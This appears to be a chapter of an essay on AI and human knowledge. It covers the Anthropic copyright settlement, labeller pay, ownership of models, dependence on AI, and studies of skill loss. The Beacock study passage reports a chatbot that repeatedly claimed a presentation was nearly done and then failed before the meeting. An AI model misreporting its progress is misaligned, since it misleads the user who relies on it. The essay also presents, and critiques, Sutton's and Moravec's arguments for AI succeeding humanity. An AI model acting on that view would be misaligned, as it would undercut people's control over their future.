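The largest payment to authors so far came from a case that resolved neither argument. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to train Claude without permission. Alsup's ruling the following June depended on how the company had obtained the books. He held that training on them was fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and called it "exceedingly transformative", as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books in bulk, strip off the bindings and scan the pages. However, the company had saved more than seven million pirated copies in a "central library", not necessarily for training, and this violated the authors' rights, according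 to the Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

Anthropic therefore faced a trial over piracy, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled in August 2025 for at least $1.5 billion. The payment comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). That is four times the $750 usual legal minimum for each infringed work, and a fiftieth of the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. Some authors objected that it was too little. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, thought they had misjudged the risks of a trial. She gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. About 350 authors had opted out, and several of their lawsuits continue.

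The settlement covers far fewer books than Anthropic downloaded, partly because it includes only books with copyrights registered in the United States within certain time limits. The translator would have received nothing from it for her website.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and the settlement gives it no permission to train on protected works in future, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). But under Alsup's reading of the law, the company needs no permission to train on books it has bought. Thubron notes in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that Alsup's ruling sets no binding national precedent and that no appeal court will review it in this case.

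Authors have only just begun to receive the money. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced a first round of payments for the week of 23 November 2026, covering about 70% of each award. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund. The novelist Courtney Milan wrote that her first instalment had arrived. Infobae reports that she put it at about $2,200 a book, before any split among a book's rights holders, and expected the remainder early in 2027.

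That division has caused a lot of trouble. In NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout*, the novelist April Henry complains that HarperCollins claimed part of the payment for a book whose rights had returned to her in 2007. She has 22 books in the settlement and expects around $20,000 or more, less than a third of what she would get if she kept the full payment for each. Textbook authors receive only 10 to 15% of the payment for a book. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, suspects the publishers of poor record-keeping rather than greed. Disputed books wait for a later round, and a neutral court-appointed official can decide the cases the parties can't resolve.

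The settlement is an odd measure of fair return. It gives roughly the same sum to a bestseller as to a forgotten manual, regardless of how much either contributed to Claude. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought one second-hand copy of every book. The case does show how much authors gain by negotiating as a group, which a class action allowed them to do. Even so, Anthropic has since raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, roughly sixty times what it agreed to pay them.

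### Workers who agreed and were paid

Some contributors did agree, and companies paid them. Data labellers mark what a picture shows, sort texts into categories and rate a model's answers. In 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and suicide so that engineers could build a filter for such material. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Some labellers described lasting distress. Sama disputed parts of this account and said it had made counselling available.

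The pay was not unusual. Hara and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), studied an online marketplace for small tasks, many of which produce data for machine learning. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Defenders of the industry say that these jobs often pay better than the local alternatives and that nobody has to take them. Both claims may be true, but the jobs could still be exploitative. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a bargain can be voluntary, benefit both sides, and still exploit one of them. Suppose a sailor demands a drowning man's life savings in return for a rope. The man is much better off accepting, but the sailor has used the man's desperation to take an unfair share of the gain.

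On Wertheimer's account, the labellers' complaint may be justified, although one would still have to say what a fair share is. Companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers far more to write and grade answers. Training a model therefore doesn't require anyone to work for $2 an hour, and the difference in pay probably reflects the labellers' other options as much as the value of their labels.

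The translator's position is somewhere in between. Whenever she corrects a machine draft, the bad sentence and her improved version together make excellent training data. Her agency pays her for the correction but may pay nothing for its use in training. If correcting drafts is the only work on offer, she can hardly refuse to help train the system that is replacing her.

### Common knowledge in private machines

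Even if a company had asked and paid everyone, it would still own the model. Karl Marx considered a similar problem in February 1858, in the private notebook pages now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. His account begins with the division of labour, in which a workshop breaks a craft into ever simpler operations until someone can build a machine to perform them. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli, 2019) traces this idea to Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines and thought that every new machine imitates an earlier division of labour among people.

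The worker's skill then passes to the machine along with the tool, as does scientific knowledge, which Marx attributed to a "social brain". But the factory owner owns the machine, so what many people learned over generations now looks like a property of his equipment, and he can use it to produce more with fewer workers. The worker steps aside and becomes what Marx called a "watchman and regulator".

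This describes the translator's working day rather well. Marx went on to predict that the arrangement would destroy itself, because owners measure wealth in hours of labour while making production depend less and less on them. He expected workers to eventually claim the time saved as their own. That has not happened, and Spence argues in *Marx against Marx* that the prediction rests on a narrow idea of value, inconsistent with *Capital*, which Marx published a decade later.

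Spence also thinks that recent admirers misread the Fragment as a prophecy of the knowledge economy because of the phrase "general intellect", which occurs in it only once. On his reading, every society has its own body of shared knowledge, and Marx thought it was new that machinery could absorb so much of it. This reading makes the Fragment more useful for thinking about AI, because people have been writing down what they know for thousands of years, but until recently nobody could use the accumulated writing without employing people who had read it.

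The comparison is weaker for what the owner takes. Knowledge is non-rival, so the translator's pages are still online and anyone can learn from them. Only the company has the trained model, the very large set of numbers that does the translating. The problem is therefore that people have no say over a machine their knowledge made possible, and critics are wrong to complain that AI companies have stolen the knowledge itself, because people still have it.

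A model also differs from a loom in that people can download it. Several companies, including Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, have published open-weight models, releasing the numbers that make up each model so that others can run and alter it. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use, contains 671 billion of these numbers. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes of memory, so running the full model requires expensive equipment. DeepSeek also published smaller models that run on an ordinary computer. Other companies keep their models private but offer cheap or free access. A student whose town has no library may get more from a free chatbot than she could ever have contributed to one, and for most people this access will probably be the largest benefit they get in return for their contributions.

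However, access gives people less than possession does. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. It restored the model for paying customers after many of them protested. No company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But open-weight models usually come without their training data, so users can't see whose work went into them, and the developer alone decides whether to publish the next version. Open weights and cheap access give people back much of the ability that their knowledge made possible, but very little say in what happens to it.

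### What kind of recipient a machine is

Even if everyone had consented and the public owned the model, some people would still object to giving human intelligence to something artificial. In his essay "Nature", published in 1874, after his death, John Stuart Mill examined the assumption behind this objection, that what is natural is good. He argued that "nature" can mean either everything that exists and happens, including what people do, or only what happens without human intervention.

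Mill argued that neither meaning can guide conduct. If nature includes everything, people follow it whatever they do, and a steam engine is as natural as a waterfall. If nature excludes human intervention, then every useful action interferes with it, since people dig, build and treat diseases because they want something better than what would otherwise happen. Nature in this sense also kills people in ways we would hang a murderer for. The artificial origin of AI is therefore no objection to it.

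The recipient can still matter under Mill's argument. People have long passed on what they know to children, pupils, corporations and libraries, which differ in ways that have little to do with whether they are natural or artificial.

| Recipient | Who answers for its mistakes | Shares human vulnerability | How it multiplies | How others learn its reasons | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
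| Child | Parents at first, then the child | Yes | It doesn't | By asking, with mixed results | Nobody |
| Pupil | The pupil, once qualified | Yes | By teaching others, over years | By asking | Nobody |
| Corporation | The corporation, and sometimes its directors | No, though it can go bankrupt | By opening branches | From its records, if a court insists | Shareholders |
| Library | Its staff and authors | No | Book by book | By reading the books | Usually a public body |
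| AI system | Its developer or user, if anyone | No | Almost instantly | By testing it, with partial success | Usually a company |

Accountability matters a great deal, but it doesn't require a living recipient. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that corporations have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn. Legislators dealt with this, imperfectly, by making corporations liable for damages. They could similarly hold the companies behind AI systems liable, although it can be hard to say who should be held responsible for a particular decision.

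Shared vulnerability is harder to replace. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that people learn to care for one another within networks of giving and receiving, because everyone is helpless at some point. Parents who teach a child may one day depend on her, and a pupil who becomes a doctor knows what it is like to be ill. An AI system has no stake of this kind in the people it serves, so the company that makes it must build in whatever consideration it shows them. This hardly matters when the system checks spelling, but it matters more when someone asks it whether to stop treatment for a dying parent.

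Copying a model also copies its mistakes, which makes them harder to catch by comparing outputs. Suppose that two translators each misread a certain kind of clause once in a hundred times. If their errors are independent, they will both misread the same clause about once in ten thousand times, so a client who compares their versions will catch nearly every mistake. Human errors are not fully independent, because a clause that confuses one reader often confuses another. But two identical copies of a model, given the same text and settings, will tend to misread it together, about once in a hundred times, and comparing their versions will not reveal the mistake. However, a developer who fixes an error can fix it in every copy.

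Opacity is a weaker objection than it looks. Nobody can see inside a human translator's head either, and engineers can test a model in ways that no one could test her, such as giving it the same sentence a thousand times with one word changed each time. But people have long experience with human mistakes, and learning as much about machi​nes' mistakes will take time.

Ownership may be the most important difference. Nobody owns a child or a pupil, so each can take what she has learned elsewhere, improve on it, or use it against her teacher. Whoever teaches an AI system is in effect teaching its owner. The translator was really dealing with the company, and her complaints about consent and payment would be much the same if the learner it owned were not artificial.

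### Imitation, outgrowth or successor

Some writers regard AI as a natural outgrowth of human activity and, like a beaver's dam, a product of evolution. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly describes technology as a continuation of the process that produced life. This view usefully corrects talk of AI as something alien. But it fails as a reason to welcome AI, by Mill's argument, since leaded petrol was an outgrowth of human activity too. It can also obscure the decisions people make. For example, people at Anthropic chose to download its library of pirated books, and that choice meant someone could be sued over it.

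Pope Leo XIV draws a much sharper line between people and machines. According to the Vatican's notice of the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026), his letter is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to industrial capitalism. *Rerum Novarum* held that a wage can be unjust even when the worker has agreed to it, which is close to Wertheimer's point about exploitation.

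*Magnifica Humanitas* claims that AI imitates some functions of intelligence but has neither conscience nor understanding. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, had argued this more fully. It holds that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth, whereas a machine only performs tasks. It concludes that matching a person's performance on a task does not make a machine equally intelligent, and that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

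The claim about understanding is open to dispute, because some philosophers think that understanding consists in being able to do certain things, and on that view a good enough imitation would be real understanding. The dispute matters less than one might expect for deciding what to delegate. Mathematicians are right to rely on Lean to check proofs, even though nobody supposes that it understands them.

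Conscience matters more in practice. If a client sent the translator a contract she knew was fraudulent, she could refuse to translate it. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal from every copy at once. To overcome the translator's refusal, someone would have to persuade, bribe or frighten her, and then start again with the next translator. Leo's view is therefore most convincing for work in which somebody may have to refuse, and one need not be Catholic to accept that part of it. It gives no general reason to keep machines away from other work.

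Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton are at the opposite extreme. Moravec, a roboticist, described intelligent machines in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's offspring, built in our likeness and eventually able to surpass us. He thought that culture has become a more important inheritance than genes, and that machines can carry it further than bodies can. He is right that descent need not be biological. Adoptive parents don't love their children less because they share no genes, and a teacher can take pride in a pupil who outdoes her.

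Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, gave a more explicit argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity or can decide how the world should develop. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, he said, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that succession from people to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable, and he encourages people to take some pride in it.

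The step from intelligence to power is the weakest, because the cleverest people have rarely governed the rest. An institution can hold power over people and machines more capable than its members, at least while it controls what they need. Sutton's first point is true of humanity as a whole, but governments have sometimes restrained a technology without a world authority, as most have with human cloning. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as inevitability does not make death good.

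The comparison with children also leaves out some of the reasons parents are content to be succeeded. Parents usually expect their children to have lives worth living and to care about at least some of what they cared about. Nobody knows whether a machine that outlasted us would have experiences, and if it did, owning it might be wrong. Moravec and Sutton could answer that people should build successors whose lives and values would be worth having. That would make the prospect more attractive, but it would not entitle them to accept it for anyone else. A parent may step aside for her own child, but the succession they describe would include everybody, and most people have had no more opportunity to refuse it than the translator had to refuse the use of her pages.

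## When reliance becomes dependence

People can easily refuse a machine while they can still manage without it. The translator relies on an online dictionary, in that she expects it to work and plans her day accordingly, but if the website closed she would use another. Her agency relies on its translation system in the same sense. But if it has since let most of its translators go, it can't stop using the system without losing clients. Premise 3 of the argument is that delegation tends to move people from her position towards the agency's.

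### Three tests

Three things determine how much people depend on a system: how much of the work they could still do if it stopped tomorrow, how long they would take to recover, and whether another supplier could replace it. Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently.

Many adults have forgotten long division and could do little of a calculator's work unaided. They are hardly dependent on their calculators, though, because they can easily replace one that breaks. It would be different if every calculator failed at once. So before applying the tests, one has to specify whether a device, a company's service or a whole technology has stopped working.

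Satellite navigation is a less clear-cut case. A driver who loses it can usually get home by reading road signs, and if only her app has failed, she can quickly open another. But all the apps use satellites. The United States, Russia, China and the European Union each run their own satellite system, and many phones can use several of them, but the systems broadcast on similar frequencies, so jamming one often jams the rest. Phone networks and power grids also use precise time signals from these satellites, though few drivers would think of this when considering what they could lose.

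Electricity does badly on all three tests. Without it most work stops, and a household's own efforts won't bring the grid back sooner. Even where households can choose their electricity company, switching doesn't help in a power cut because the companies share the same wires. Yet almost nobody thinks we should give up electricity. Instead, hospitals buy generators and governments regulate the companies that run the grid.

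It is harder to tell whether a firm has become dependent on an AI system that drafts its reports, because that requires knowing what the firm has done with its staff.

### A firm that writes reports

The figures in this example are invented. Ten people at a firm once wrote 100 reports a month each, or 1,000 in all. The firm then bought an AI system that drafts the reports, and four people now produce the same 1,000 by checking and editing its drafts. They are out of practice, so each could write only 70 a month unaided. If the system fails, the firm can produce

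4 × 70 = 280 reports a month,

which is 28% of its output.

The departures account for more of this loss than the decline in skill. If the four remaining writers had kept all their skill, the firm could still produce only 400 reports, or 40%. If all ten writers had stayed and become just as rusty, it could produce 700, or 70%. A firm that sends its four remaining writers on refresher courses may therefore still be badly dependent.

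Suppose the four need three months to get back to 100 reports a month each, and the firm needs nine months to hire and train six more people. If, for simplicity, each improvement comes all at once, the firm writes 280 reports a month for three months and 400 a month for the next six. It falls 5,760 reports short, which is nearly six months of normal output. If it can switch to another company's system in two weeks, it falls only 360 short.

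A good substitute reduces the loss to a sixteenth, but only if it is available when needed. The other system has to handle the same documents to the same standard, and its owner needs enough capacity to serve all the failed company's customers at once. If both companies rent their computers from the same cloud provider, they may fail together. The nine months could also be too short, because if every firm in the industry has cut its staff in the same way, there may be few trained report writers left to hire.

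This dependence matters even if the system never breaks down. The supplier may raise its price, and a firm that would lose 72% of its output by leaving would have little choice but to pay. The supplier may also withdraw a model that works well, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Plato on writing

The worry that a useful invention weakens its users is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented writing and told King Thamus it would make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answered that an inventor is not the best judge of his own invention, and that Theuth's affection for writing had led him to claim the opposite of its real effect. Thamus said people who relied on writing would stop exercising their memories. They would also read a great deal without being taught, and so would appear wise while remaining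 mostly ignorant.

Forgetfulness would make people dependent on their scrolls. The appearance of wisdom is a different problem, since people with excellent memories can also overestimate what they understand. This problem belongs with premise 4, about trust.

Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions, so a reader who asks what it means gets the same words again. A chatbot can rephrase a claim or produce reasons for it. But that may make a false appearance of wisdom harder to detect, because a student can now also get an answer to the follow-up question that would have exposed him. Socrates did allow writing one serious use, as a reminder to people who already know the subject. The translator already knows the subject when she reads a machine's draft, unlike a trainee who has never translated a page.

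Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today could recite an epic poem. He was wrong if he thought this justified rejecting writing, and we know of his objection only because Plato wrote it down. People now depend on writing almost completely, but pencils are cheap and no company can take away the alphabet. Those who cite Thamus to dismiss every such worry tend to overlook how this differs from depending on a machine that a company controls.

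### Butler on machines

*Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding by selecting the most useful ones. Butler expected machines to succeed us and to treat us much as we treat horses and dogs. People might even be better off, but they would not be in charge. He therefore called for every machine to be destroyed, and wrote that any objection that this was impossible proved that "the mischief is already done".

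It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, but the last step of the argument doesn't follow. Although people can't give up all machines at once, they may still be able to give up any particular one. Airlines, for example, gave up Concorde.

Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, and a much better argument appears in the version in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, called "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author is a scholar in a country that has banned machinery. He argues that people could become slaves to machines without ever choosing to, because each new machine is worth having, the changes come too gradually to alarm anyone, and people arrange their lives around the machines they already have. He says that if people lost every machine, along with the knowledge of how to make more, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. The scholar's countrymen were persuaded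 and destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years.

Much of this argument doesn't depend on competition between users. A retired man who drives only for pleasure can gradually lose his sense of direction by relying on satellite navigation. But if he notices and minds, he can switch it off on Sundays and accept a few wrong turnings. Butler needs competition for his further claim that people who see they are becoming dependent still can't stop. His scholar observes that whoever neglects the best machines falls behind those who use them, and suffers for it.

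Suppose that a rival of the report-writing firm uses the same system but keeps all ten writers as a precaution, at £3,000 a month each. The six extra salaries add £18,000 a month to its costs, or £18 to each of its 1,000 monthly reports. In a year when the system doesn't fail, customers notice only the higher price, and the rival may go out of business before it needs the extra writers. Each firm may therefore have good reason to cut its staff, even if all of them would prefer an industry with more writers in reserve. Governments deal with a similar problem in banking by requiring every bank to hold capital, so that no bank loses business by being prudent.

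Competition between suppliers has the opposite effect, since it gives a dependent firm another supplier to switch to. The worst arrangement is many firms competing fiercely while all buying from the same AI company. Butler's argument is much weaker where users hardly compete. A court, for example, does not lose cases to faster courts, so it can keep its clerks in practice if the public is willing to pay for them.

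The argument does not require machines to want power, although Butler wrote as if they did. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" for growing dependence on AI in mental tasks that people used to do themselves. They count it among the risks that can arise without any single system behaving badly.

### Why people keep delegating

Butler assumed that people adopt machines because each one is useful. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, give a fuller account of the motives. In the spring of 2025 they followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day, through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. These people most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. Some valued the time they saved, including a woman in Singapore who could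 now take two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Others said that chatbots helped them organise their thoughts, manage their feelings or deal with institutions. One father felt able to judge the specialists treating his autistic son.

Mistakes did little to discourage such users. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her with much more important things, such as leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a false figure in some investment advice was also untroubled. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. People can evidently come to depend on a system even if they don't think it is very accurate.

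Many of them also worried about becoming dependent. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. But the people who worried did not plan to change their habits, which is what Butler would have predicted. There was even some sign of competition. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and her male colleagues' new respect for her. If she is right, those colleagues have a reason to use it too.

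The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains and used chatbots for the widest range of things. One American with several jobs, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, used a chatbot as a personal trainer, nutritionist and adviser. She has fewer alternatives than someone who uses a chatbot just as much but can also ask a doctor and close friends, so she is more dependent on it. She may also have gained more from it, so taking it away would not help her.

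There is reason for some caution about these findings. Beacock and several of the other researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot, and they recruited 51 people who already used one daily. The study can identify these users' motives but not how common those motives are. The gains are also self-reported, and Beacock and colleagues warn that people who feel more capable may not become more capable in the long run.

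### Everyone depends on something

Nobody in a modern city could survive alone for long. Most of us can't grow wheat, set a broken leg or repair a boiler, but we don't regard ourselves as the slaves of farmers, surgeons and plumbers. If dependence were an objection in itself, it would be an objection to civilised life. This answers Butler's letter, in which he treats being unable to do without machines as servitude.

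It is only a partial answer to the worry about AI, because we can depend on bakers comfortably for reasons that may not carry over. There are many bakers, they don't all fall ill on the same morning, and they train apprentices. By buying bread, people who can't bake help to keep the skill of baking alive. A firm that buys drafts from a machine stops paying people to write them. If every firm does the same, the ability to write reports doesn't move from one group of people to another, as baking did, but may gradually disappear from people altogether. (Whether we have good reason to believe what bakers, surgeons or machines tell us is a separate matter.)

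Dependence is also easier to live with when it is mutual. Butler pointed out that the machines of his day needed people to feed, repair and build them, and thought this would make them kind masters. An AI company likewise needs its customers as a group, but it can lose any one of them much more easily than a customer that has rebuilt its business around the company's system can do without the company.

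### Otto's notebook

A more radical reply is that the machine isn't really separate from its user. Butler also thought of this, in a second newspaper article that he worked into *Erewhon*, where another philosopher describes machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a man with a spade has a longer forearm, and complaining that he depends on the spade is as odd as complaining that he depends on his arm.

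Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, make a similar claim about thinking. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a device in the brain rotated the shape, we would call the rotation part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to classify it differently when it happens on a screen.

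Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

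Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person might look up as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he almost always consults it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry earlier, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary. The notebook is reliable enough if the information is generally there when Otto needs it. He could lose the notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory through drink or surgery.

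Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that this confuses causing a thought with being part of it. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with their joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Coffee may help a translator find the right word, but nobody thinks the coffee does some of the translating. Similarly, Otto's notebook may cause him to remember the address without being part of his memory.

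Clark answered Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. He replied that nobody claims a notebook thinks on its own, and that a single brain cell doesn't think either but can belong to a larger system that does. This answers the joke, but it leaves open how to tell the parts of such a system from things that merely affect it. The two sides disagree less than the joke suggests. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the body, but deny that any actual mind does.

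Otto's notebook is a poor model for generative AI, which produces text, pictures and the like. The notebook contains only what Otto put there, but the translator can't have already accepted the sentence on her screen, because it didn't exist a second ago. If she accepts it automatically, as Otto accepts his entries, she isn't doing the job her agency pays her for. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual conditions suit passive tools, and that a tool which generates content is a second source of purposeful action. They compare it to clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Clark has come to a related view. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) find the original conditions ill-suited to buildings that learn their occupants' habits and adjust themselves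 in the background.

Clark remains optimistic about the general idea of extending our minds with technology. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature" to build thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. He may well be right about our nature, but people can extend their minds well or badly, and Mill's argument against treating the natural as good applies here too.

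Even if Clark is right, the extended mind does not make dependence harmless. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, losing it is worse than losing a possession. Clark and Chalmers themselves suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. They also ask whether Otto would believe a false entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. Something similar could easily happen to the user of an AI system, since the supplier can change the model overnight. Brains fail too, but a failure in a supplier's system affects all its users on the same day, while a lapse in Inga's memory affects only her.

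### The abacus and the calculator

The complexity scientist David Krakauer offers a more practical way to tell good dependence from bad. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he divides the tools people think with into two groups. People learn from using complementary tools. For example, those who have practised long enough on an abacus can put it away and calculate by moving imaginary beads. Competitive tools, such as calculators and satellite navigation, do the work without the user learning how to do it. Krakauer puts machine learning in this second group.

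John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, finds these definitions imprecise but explains the difference well. Someone with a calculator can quickly find that 1,237 × 456 is 564,072. The calculator follows a method but doesn't show it, so its user has no method to reproduce in her head when the calculator is gone.

Krakauer's claim is weaker than the one people often attribute to him. He writes that without a competitive tool we are "no better than when we started". The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* attributes to him the stronger claim that such tools leave us worse off without them. If the writers in the example could still produce 100 reports a month unaided, the system would have taught them nothing, but it would not have harmed them. Their unaided output has fallen to 70, so they are worse off than when they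 started. Whether real users lose ability in this way has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between skills.

A language model can belong to either group, depending on how it is used. A trainee who translates a page herself, compares it with the machine's version and asks about the differences is using the machine as a teacher. If she only corrects its drafts, she may learn to spot its usual mistakes and little else. Even asking questions may not help her much if she accepts the first explanation.

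The report-writing firm has the same choice. It could have its staff write one report in ten without the machine. At their present speed, this would take more than a third of the four writers' time, so the firm would need a fifth writer to keep producing 1,000 reports a month. That would add about £3 to the cost of each report, compared with the £18 added by its rival's decision to keep all ten writers.

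## What studies show about skills people stop using

Premise 3 begins with the claim that unused abilities weaken. Users can do worse without a machine for three different reasons, but people often defend the claim by citing any study in which users did worse.

Suppose the agency's translation system fails for a day and everyone has to translate from scratch. The translator starts badly because she keeps waiting for a draft to appear, but she has suffered only an after-effect, and by the afternoon she is working as well as ever. A trainee who joined last year also does badly, because he has only ever corrected drafts and never learned the skill. The only one who has lost a skill is a third colleague, who translated well ten years ago and no longer can, however long she is given.

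Premise 3 is about people like her. Missed learning matters just as much to a profession in the long run, because trainees eventually replace experts, but teachers may be able to prevent it. An after-effect matters much less if it lasts only a few hours.

### Just after the help stops

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with American adults recruited online to test how people perform after losing AI help. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot every solution in advance, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get one. They then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had lost the chatbot solved 57%, while those who had never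 had it solved 74%. The group that lost it also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

That gap is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Someone who can't do fractions would usually miss that cutoff alone but could easily reach it with the chatbot. In total, they excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot, so the chatbot group may well have kept more people who were bad at fractions.

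Liu and colleagues noticed this and repeated the experiment with 667 people, first screening them on three easy problems without help. The chatbot group scored 71% against 77% for the others, a gap of 6 points instead of 17. The chatbot group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance. A third experiment tested 201 people on reading comprehension. Those who had lost the chatbot answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8% against 1%.

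The second experiment also suggests that how people use the help matters. Most of the chatbot group (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had a chatbot. Asking for answers may not explain the gap, because participants chose how to use the chatbot, and someone in a hurry may both ask for answers and give up sooner afterwards. The people who said they had ignored the chatbot solved 89%. They had no more help than the group without a chatbot, so the difference between those two groups must come largely from the people in them.

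Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort begins to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. There are more ordinary explanations too. The group without a chatbot had just practised on a dozen problems, and people whose chatbot had just been taken away may have been annoyed enough to skip questions. Everyone also received the same pay however they did, so they lost no money by skipping, whereas a translator with a client waiting has more reason to persist.

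The experiments don't show that AI is special in this respect, since no group had a calculator instead of AI. According to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026), Liu accepts that calculators might cause similar declines, and says she studies AI because people can use it to avoid reasoning in so many kinds of task. The researchers tested everyone immediately, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

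### Never learning the skill

The best-known study of missed learning, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), followed nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. A teacher went over a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on it with their books and laptops closed. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a version set up as a tutor. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solution and the mistakes students commonly make, and instructed it to give hints rather than the answer.

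During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor got grades 127% higher. In the exam, however, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. This is a relative figure, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

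The tutor therefore removed most of the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, even though their practice grades were more than twice as high. A school that judged the tutor by those grades would have greatly overestimated how much it taught. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot learned less than their classmates but did not think they had.

The hints may not explain the tutor's better results. The tutor had the solutions to all the problems, while the ordinary chatbot had none and often got the problems wrong, so the two differed in accuracy as well as teaching style. The exam also came at the end of the same lesson, so some of the 17% gap may have been an after-effect like the one Liu and colleagues found. A test a month later might have shown a smaller or larger gap.

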